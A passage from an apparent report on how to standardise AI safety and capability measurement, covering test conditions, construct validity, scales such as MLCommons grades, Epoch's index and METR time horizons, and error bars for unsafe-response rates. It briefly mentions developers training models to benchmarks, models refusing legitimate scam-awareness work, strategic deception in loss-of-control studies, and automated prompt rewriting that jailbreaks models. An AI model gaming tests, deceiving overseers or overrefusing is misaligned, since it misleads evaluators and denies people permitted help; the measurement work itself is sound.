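The audit also can't show how the interface affects harmful compliance, because its questions test whether a model recognises bias or danger, and none of the reported scores measures whether it helps a fraudster. The audit covers only one company's model. Encarnación and colleagues deliberately left each interface's hidden instructions and other settings as they were, so they can show that the interfaces differ but not why.

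Testing the chat window was also harder because the team had to use automated browsers, rotate its internet addresses and space out its requests. If a standard requires scores for deployed products, developers will probably have to give laboratories a reliable way to test those products.

### Conditions to fix

Once the drafter has chosen a reference point, the standard has to fix the conditions that can change the result there.

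| Condition | What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact, dated version | The audit's API model had a name ending in "latest", which can later refer to a different model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and other controls on randomness | A higher temperature can greatly increase the chance of an unsafe response over many attempts |
| Instructions | The full text that the system adds to the user's request | Safety instructions on claude.ai improved a model's responses |
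| Tools | Which tools are available, including web search | Search lowered one score in the audit by 8 points |
| Compute budget | Limits on reasoning, steps and response length | A response that reaches the limit may end before the harmful part |
| Attempts | The number per request and how they combine into one result | Model A's rate above is 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten |
| Safeguards | Which filters and substitute models are active | Claude Fable 5 passed some questions to another model |
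| Answer format | Free text or multiple choice | Gringras found a difference of about 5 points on a social bias test and 20 on a sycophancy test |

Some test conditions interact, such as temperature and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures. With one attempt, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With 49 attempts, it rose with temperature because more requests gained a small chance of success. A laboratory that recorded the temperature but not the number of attempts would omit the more important setting.

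Fixing every test condition is not always right. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but using the same prompts and settings only when that suits the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better prompt.

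The fraud example concerns an ordinary request, so every laboratory should send the same words. To measure how much help a skilled criminal could get, the standard could instead fix the effort, such as 20 hours of work and a set amount of computing, and let each laboratory look for the best prompts. NAAIMES recommends that testers who refine their prompts record every change and its effect.

This applies the guide beyond its stated scope. NAAIMES mostly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a test of harmful compliance is both. The guide builds on a draft by NIST, the US standards agency, which took public comments on it until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

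### Measuring the wrong thing precisely

Two laboratories can get the same score from a test that is useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Every laboratory would get the same count, but it would have nothing to do with safety. This test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

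Real examples are less obvious. Wallach and colleagues point to tests of mathematical reasoning whose scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. That frequency should be irrelevant to reasoning, so the scores may partly reflect familiarity with the numbers.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such weaknesses in 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced tests for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the papers and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept (for example, "harmlessness") had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

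These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 8.1% of the papers were about alignment, so the overall figures mostly describe other kinds of tests. But "harmful compliance" is close to "harmlessness", so a drafter should expect the same difficulty.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. A model's results on math olympiad problems may be reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. In the fraud example, a score of 3% can support the claim that a model rarely gives usable help with requests like those in the test. The claim that the model won't increase fraud needs much more evidence, since criminals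 might reword their requests or use the model for tasks outside the definition.

Wallach and colleagues list several ways to check validity, and a drafter could apply them to the fraud measurand before adopting it. Fraud investigators could look for common types of fraud missing from the measurand's list. A laboratory could compare the scores with those from another trusted test of help with fraud. It could check that models don't score low just because they refuse every question about banking. After release, it could check whether models with higher scores turn up more often in fraud cases, though their popularity would also affect this. The drafter should also consider side effects, such as models refusing to help banks write training material about scams.

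### Agreement by category

Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a method from psychology to compare the five tests in their crossed study by category of harm. If two tests both measure privacy violations, they should rank models similarly on privacy. The two privacy rankings should also match each other more closely than either matches the same test's ranking on an unrelated harm, such as fraud. Otherwise, the rankings may depend more on the test than on the harm.

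They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Category | Same harm, different tests | Different harms, same test |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
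| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Agreement on the same harm was higher than agreement within a test in only the first four of the ten categories. In three of these four, the difference was less than 0.01. With only 13 models, a few changes of rank could reverse such small differences, so the count of four is not very informative.

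Different tests ranked the models similarly in six categories, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.85, but the correlations were below 0.4 for hate, political campaigning and privacy. A buyer who wanted the model with the best privacy score could therefore get quite different answers from different tests.

Within a test, the rankings for different harms were almost as similar as the rankings for fraud across tests. One likely reason is that the models with their refusals removed comply with nearly everything, so they rank as unsafe in every category. Even where the fraud scores correlate highly across tests, they may therefore mostly reflect a general willingness to comply. They are better evidence of which models refuse less overall than of which are especially bad at refusing fraud. Two tests can also rank models similarly but report different unsafe rates.

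Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, so one test's privacy prompts may cover different things from another's. They call this analysis exploratory for that reason, and the low correlations don't prove that privacy can't be measured. Two laboratories that used the same written definition of a privacy violation might agree much better, but nobody has tested this with these prompts.

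### Whether to start with the concrete categories

A standard could begin with harms that people can define concretely, such as fraud and physical harm, and leave the contested ones until later. Salaudeen and colleagues support this approach by arguing that an imperfect test can still justify a narrow claim. RCPI was a similar compromise, since it measures input power rather than link quality.

The objection is that the contested properties may matter most. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics test. Similarly, a government worried about AI in elections won't learn much from a fraud score.

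Some of the most serious risks are also the hardest to define. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for judging studies of these risks. To get the best grade on construct validity, a study has to separate the behaviour it measures from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy. A model might give the same false answer to please the user or to hide a plan, so counting false answers isn't enough to tell the two apart.

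Starting with what is easy to measure can also distort priorities. NAAIMES warns that automated scoring can lead testers to favour concepts that a machine can score easily. If a standard covered only fraud, developers would have a reason to improve their fraud scores first, and some buyers would treat a good fraud score as proof that a model was safe.

These are strong reasons not to call the first set of scores a measure of "safety", but a fraud measurand may still be useful for decisions about fraud. For a contested property, a drafter could write several measurands and name each one after what it counts. One privacy measurand could cover responses that reveal a private person's details, and another could cover step-by-step help with secret surveillance. A model might do well on one and badly on the other, and an employer and a domestic violence charity could reasonably care about different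 ones. Where people can't agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the concept excludes.

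## Choosing a unit and a scale

The fraud measurand already has a unit, the percentage of requests that get usable help. But developers and testers also report AI results as grades, index points and hours of human work, and a drafter has to decide which of these suits the quantity.

It helps to ask whether each unit means anything outside the test, whether equal steps on its scale represent equal differences in what is measured, where the scale ends, and whether a result holds when the test items change. RCPI does well on all four questions because it has a physical unit, even steps and a published range, and an engineer can check it with any signal of known power.

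| Unit | Meaning outside the test | Equal steps | Where it runs out | New test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure frequency | Expected failures, if real requests resemble the prompts | Equal in number of failures only | Near 0% | Can change the result completely |
| Grade relative to a reference model | Better or worse than a known model | No, the bands are unequal | At the top grade | Matter less if they affect both models alike |
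| Capability index | None by itself | Yes, by construction | No maximum, but it needs tests that models neither ace nor fail | Small shifts, if enough models take both old and new tests |
| Human task length | Hours of skilled work | Not for short tasks | When the longest tasks become too easy | Trends hold better than single values |

### Failure frequency

*AILuminate* (2025), the paper that describes MLCommons' safety test, gives the simplest formula:

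score = violating responses ÷ all responses × 100%

The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, defamation and privacy. MLCommons keeps the prompts confidential so that developers can't tune their models to them. Its goal is a score of 0.1% or less, which allows up to 12 violations in the whole test.

A frequency is meaningful outside the test because you can multiply it by the number of requests to estimate how many violating responses a chatbot will give. If a chatbot fails on 0.1% of hazardous requests and receives a million of them, it will give about 1,000 violating responses. This estimate holds only if real requests resemble the test prompts, and MLCommons' prompts come from contractors, not users. MLCommons also didn't design its list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

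Whether equal steps on a scale count as equal improvements depends on the reader's purpose. Lowering a failure rate from 50% to 49% prevents ten failures per 1,000 requests, and so does lowering it from 2% to 1%. Someone counting harmful responses can treat these as the same improvement. But the second change halves the model's failures, while the first removes only one in fifty.

A test with 1,000 prompts can't distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 requests from one that fails once in a million, because both will probably score 0%.

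The main weakness of a failure frequency is that it depends on the prompts. For MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval tested software that rewrites prompts until a model complies. In a preliminary analysis, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of rewriting. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only one needs to know how hard the attacker tried.

### Grades relative to a reference model

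MLCommons turns the frequency into a grade by comparing it with a reference:

relative score = system's score ÷ reference score

To set the reference, MLCommons finds the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It then uses the worse of their scores, which guarantees both models a rating of at least "Good".

| Grade | Requirement | Score needed if the reference is 2% |
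|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times | 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

Some changes to the prompts leave the ratios between models' scores unchanged, such as a harder set that doubles every score. But PRISM Eval found that techniques effective against one system were often less effective against others, and a ratio can't correct for that.

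The reference also changes over time, unlike an anchor model, which stays fixed. A model that scores 1.2% gets a "Good" against a reference of 2%. If better small models bring the reference down to 0.7%, the unchanged model drops to "Fair". MLCommons intends this, because it wants expectations to rise as technology improves. A moving reference suits a buyer choosing among today's models, but anyone following a model over several years needs the percentages behind the grade and the date of the reference.

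The thresholds will eventually conflict. Once the reference falls below 0.2%, "Very Good" requires a score below 0.1%, which is stricter than the requirement for "Excellent".

*AILuminate* reports that the largest source of uncertainty observed so far is errors by the evaluator, a group of AI models that judges the responses. MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss few violations, so it flags many harmless responses. The resulting error band can span more than one grade. According to the paper, the reference score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades.

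Dividing by the reference doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 2% of harmless responses. A reference model that truly fails 2% of the time then scores 3.96%, and a perfectly safe model scores 2%. The ratio is 0.505, so the perfectly safe model is rated only "Good". Its 2% score also rules out "Excellent", which requires a score of 0.1%.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade means a system's risk is no higher than the reference's, not that the system is free of risk. Grades also depend on test conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" in standard use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. Besides version 1.0 of its safety test, MLCommons now has a draft jailbreak test, version 0.5, that measures how far a system's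 safety falls under attack.

### Linking two tests through an anchor model

Schools have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. It can compare two students who never answered the same question if other students answered questions from both exams.

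The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The formula is easier to use in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

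log-odds = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Suppose model X has taken only test A and model Y only test B. A laboratory has run the same anchor model on both.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 50% (log-odds 0) | 20% (log-odds −1.39) |
| Model X | 70% (log-odds 0.85) | Not tested |
| Model Y | Not tested | 40% (log-odds −0.41) |
| Distance above the anchor | 0.85 | 0.98 |

X has the higher raw score, and both models beat the anchor by 20 percentage points. But Y is further above the anchor in log-odds, so Y gets the higher result. Subtracting the anchor's log-odds removes the effect of each test's difficulty, because the anchor took the same test as the model it is compared with.

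That leaves the slope multiplied by the difference in capability. Comparing 0.85 with 0.98 therefore assumes that both tests have the same slope, and real tests often don't. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

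If test A has WeirdML's slope and test B has ARC-AGI's, X is 0.85 ÷ 0.08, or about 10.6 points, above the anchor, and Y is 0.98 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.7 points, above it. The order has reversed, and it would reverse even if test B were only about 16% steeper than test A.

A second anchor can reveal the problem, much as measuring at a second distance revealed that some Wi-Fi cards' readings changed at different rates. If the second anchor scores 60% on test A and 36% on test B, it is 0.41 above the first anchor on A and 0.81 above it on B, so B is twice as steep. Halving Y's distance to correct for this gives 0.49, well below X's 0.85. The two anchors should differ clearly in capability, or small errors in their scores will cause a large error in the slope.

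Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same quantity. The same arithmetic could link a mathematics test to a privacy test, but the result would be meaningless.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from many models and benchmarks. It includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about how capable a model is. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water to 0 and 100. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval, the range that contains its true position with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

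An ECI of 140 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Anywhere on the scale, ten more points multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is about 2.2 for WeirdML. The scale has no maximum, but Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks to measure better models.

Changing the test items has a modest effect. Each new result changes the whole fit, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI may also revisit the values of 130 and 150. Anyone quoting an ECI should therefore give the date of the fit.

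*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates. This suggests that the scale captures something real about progress, but it doesn't show that one number describes each model well. Epoch AI concedes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

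Developers can also publish only their best results or train their models for particular benchmarks. In response to the concern about selective publication, Epoch AI says it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It accepts that training for benchmarks may cause the ECI to overestimate some models.

A high ECI score doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

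Two organisations can also use the same formula and end up with different scales. Anthropic calculates its own ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the internal and public data to compare Anthropic's figures directly with Epoch AI's. A standard that used such an index would have to specify the benchmarks and anchors as well as the formula.

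### Human task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They estimated about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

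METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which in log-odds is a straight line:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. Suppose a model's horizon is two hours and b is 0.7. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter, so its log-odds are 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and the success rate is about 80%. This matches *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

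Hours of work are easier to understand than index points but easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and models usually finish much faster. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

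The unit also needs to specify the type of work it covers. METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

METR plots horizons on a scale where each doubling is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether these steps are equal for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

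Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's plot may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the exact length of task a model can complete.

Errors in the human times are another problem. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice what it should be, two models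 with measured horizons of two and four hours should have horizons of one and two hours, and the second is still double the first.

The trend also held when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR's estimate of the doubling time went from 195.8 to 196.5 days.

Models soon reached the limit of what the scale could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly all of the tasks and that few of them were very long. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

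METR published an update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

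Such tasks extend the range but are harder to score. Software can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether an evaluation is useful, so capability tests start to have the same trouble with scorers as safety tests. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned in October that longer tasks might not follow the same relation between human time and difficulty.

### Why capability has better scales than safety

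*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) observed that reporting was fairly standardised for the best-known capability tests but mostly not for safety tests. It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on the leading models.

Part of the reason is that people agree more about success than about harm. A program either passes its checks or it doesn't, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed about whether the same answer was unsafe. Safety scores can also fall outside the 10% to 90% range that Epoch AI looks for. Anthropic's models, for example, pass its tests of single harmful requests more than 99% of the time.

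Human work also provides an outside comparison for capability. For safety, the nearest equivalent might be the effort an attacker needs. PRISM Eval plans to look for such a measure in how quickly its rewritten prompts start to succeed. A company could use an estimate of an attacker's working hours to decide how well to protect a product. But since different techniques work against different models, the result would depend on which techniques the attacker knew. A 50% level would also be far too lenient for many harms. METR doesn't report even a 99% time horizon, because doing so would require many more tasks and one broken task could distort the result.

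Some evidence suggests that a statistical safety scale is possible. The research institute Ai2 applied item response theory to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* reports two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, although the software was not given labels for what each benchmark was meant to measure. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

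But several of the safety benchmarks didn't fit the safety dimension well. Scores on BBQ, a social bias test, and WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, depended more on reasoning. WMDP counts a missing answer as a success, so models with better reasoning did worse on it, and a model could look safe just because it knew little. HarmBench's copyright questions were also much less related to safety than its other questions. Like Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings by category, the safety dimension may also partly reflect a general readiness to refuse.

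### One safety unit or several

MLCommons gives each system a single overall grade because people without technical training have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy the system. It also publishes a grade for each hazard.

Any overall result needs weights, even if nobody states them. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, so a defamatory answer counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P fails on 1% of fraud requests and 5% of privacy requests, and model Q fails on 4% and 3%. With equal weights, P has the lower average failure rate, 3% against 3.5%. If privacy counts three times as much as fraud, Q's is lower, 3.25% against 4%.

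In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of how the models affect users. The rankings changed with the choice of benchmark, the simulated user's age and the scoring weights. An average can also hide a trade-off. Stanford HAI reports that, in recent studies, training methods that improved one property, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

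A standard would therefore do better to report a small set of separate results. Each would give the failure frequency for one named harm, such as fraud or the exposure of private details, alongside the same anchor model's frequency on the same prompts. All would be percentages, but nobody would have to treat 1% for one harm as equal to 1% for another. A buyer who needs a single number could choose weights and combine the results.

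Reporting both frequencies also means that the drafter doesn't have to choose between ratios and log-odds, because a reader can calculate either from the published percentages. At low failure rates, the two methods give almost the same answer. If a model fails 1% of the time and the anchor 2%, the ratio is 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69, and the difference in log-odds is −0.70.

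## Calculating the error and setting a tolerance

A published failure frequency needs a statement of how far off it may be. Suppose the scorer in the fraud test flags 200 of 1,000 responses as unsafe, a rate of 20%. The calculation below adds one source of error at a time, using numbers invented for illustration. The final estimate is 23.1%, with an error of up to 11.5 percentage points either way.

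### Sampling error

The 1,000 prompts are a sample of all the requests that fit the definition, and a different sample would give a slightly different rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the usual way to estimate how much the rate would vary between samples.

Count each flagged response as 1 and every other response as 0, so that their average is the flagged rate, p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. Flagged responses have a share p and a distance 1 − p, and the others have a share 1 − p and a distance p, so the variance is:

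p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.2, this is 0.16. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate for all such requests:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.16 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0126

The standard error is 1.26 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them are within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the result is 20%, plus or minus 2.5 points.

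The right interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the measurand were the unsafe rate on these exact 1,000 prompts, the choice of prompts would cause no error, leaving only the randomness in the model's answers, and 2.5 points would be too wide. The fraud measurand covers a class of requests, so it needs the wider interval. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, warns that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

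Repeating each prompt reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this can change the average score and increase the differences between questions.

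A laboratory can estimate the two parts of the error separately to decide whether to add questions or repeats. Keller and colleagues do this with a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. NIST describes two tasks on which AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they were less consistent on each question. Extra questions would therefore help more with the table problems, and extra repeats would help more with the logic problems. Mixed models can also give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data.

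### Prompts that come in families

Test writers often produce prompts in families, such as ten wordings of the same fake message from a bank. A model that complies with one wording will probably comply with others, so ten related prompts are less informative than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts form 100 families of ten, and any two results in the same family have a correlation of 0.3. (At 0 they would be unrelated, and at 1 they would always match.) Let v be the variance of a single result. The total for a family of m prompts has m of these variances, plus a shared part for each of the m × (m − 1) ways to pair one prompt with another:

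variance of the family's total = m × v + m × (m − 1) × correlation × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be m × v, so the expression in brackets is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Different families are independent, so the same factor applies to the overall rate. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, to 2.43 points, and the interval widens to 4.8 points either way. The 1,000 prompts give about as precise an estimate as 270 independent ones would.

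Miller's own formula uses the actual results for every pair of prompts within a family, so it doesn't require families of equal size or a single correlation. On MGSM, a test that asks the same mathematics problems in ten languages, it gave a standard error 1.88 times the simple one. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so 0.3 is a plausible value for families of ten. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error was three times the simple one.

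### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Suppose the scorer catches 80% of unsafe responses and clears 98% of safe ones. It then raises a false alarm on 2% of safe responses. If t is the true unsafe rate, the flagged rate is:

flagged rate = 0.80 × t + 0.02 × (1 − t) = 0.02 + 0.78 × t

Setting the flagged rate to 0.20 and solving gives t = 0.18 ÷ 0.78, or 23.1%. You can check this by counting. Of about 231 unsafe responses the scorer catches 185, and it wrongly flags 15 of the 769 safe ones, which makes 200. The general formula is:

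true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form, under the assumption that the scorer does better than random guessing. Dividing by 0.78 also increases the standard error to 2.43 ÷ 0.78, or 3.12 points, which widens the interval to 6.1 points either way.

The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. This scorer's false alarms and missed unsafe responses cancel out when the true rate is 9.1%. If a model is unsafe 1% of the time, the scorer would flag 2.8% of its responses, nearly three times the true rate, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

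So far, the calculation assumes that the laboratory knows the scorer's error rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from responses that people have also labelled. In the formula for the true rate, a small error in the flagged rate changes the answer by 1 ÷ 0.78 times as much. For a small error in the false-alarm rate the multiplier is (1 − t) ÷ 0.78, and for the catch rate it is t ÷ 0.78. If the three errors are independent, you square the multipliers and add:

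variance of the true rate = (A + (1 − t)² × B + t² × C) ÷ 0.78²

Here A, B and C are the variances of the flagged rate, the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. With human labels for 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses, B is 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100 and C is 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100. The interval widens from ±6.1 to ±7.1 points. Lee and colleagues give the same formula with small-sample adjustments.

When the unsafe rate is low, the false-alarm rate matters most. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, an error of half a point in the false-alarm rate moves the corrected rate by about 0.6 points. A laboratory testing a fairly safe model should therefore label mostly safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

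A laboratory can also estimate the combined error by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, and kept each paper's pairs together to preserve the clustering. It also drew new error rates for GPT-5.4 and used them in the correction. The middle 95% of the corrected rates formed the interval.

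The correction can also fail when a laboratory reuses one set of error rates for several models. Suppose the scorer catches 80% of model A's unsafe responses but only 60% of model B's, because B's responses contain more hedging. A's true unsafe rate is 20% and B's is 25%. The scorer flags 17.6% of A's responses and 16.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 20% for A and 18.6% for B, which wrongly ranks B as the safer model.

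*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, where two judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measures a judge by its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0.78 for the scorer here. One of the judges had a value of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this value, so any mismatch between models has a larger effect as the value falls. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing its error rates between them.

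### Adding the differences between laboratories

The calculation so far covers a single laboratory. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the first part of a series known as ISO 5725, has a basic model with three terms, which amounts to:

result = general mean + laboratory's own bias + random error

Repeatability depends only on the random error, while reproducibility also depends on the laboratories' biases. If the bias and the random error are independent, their variances add.

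Suppose the laboratories' biases have a standard deviation of 5 points. The random error from the previous step is 3.12 points, so the total is √(3.12² + 5²), or 5.89 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives ±11.5 points.

| Step | Unsafe rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval, either way (points) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 20.0% | 1.26 | 2.5 | Prompts are independent and drawn at random |
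| Families of ten | 20.0% | 2.43 | 4.8 | Correlation is 0.3 within families and zero between them |
| Scorer's mistakes | 23.1% | 3.12 | 6.1 | The laboratory knows the scorer's error rates, which are the same for all responses |
| Differences between laboratories | 23.1% | 5.89 | 11.5 | Biases average out to zero and don't depend on the random error |

With the two sets of 100 labelled responses, the last interval would be 12.1 points. The 5 points must also exclude differences caused only by each laboratory's choice of prompts, or the calculation will count that error twice.

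The differences between laboratories account for 72% of the final variance. Even with unlimited prompts, the interval would be ±9.8 points, so a more detailed procedure would help this laboratory more than a longer test.

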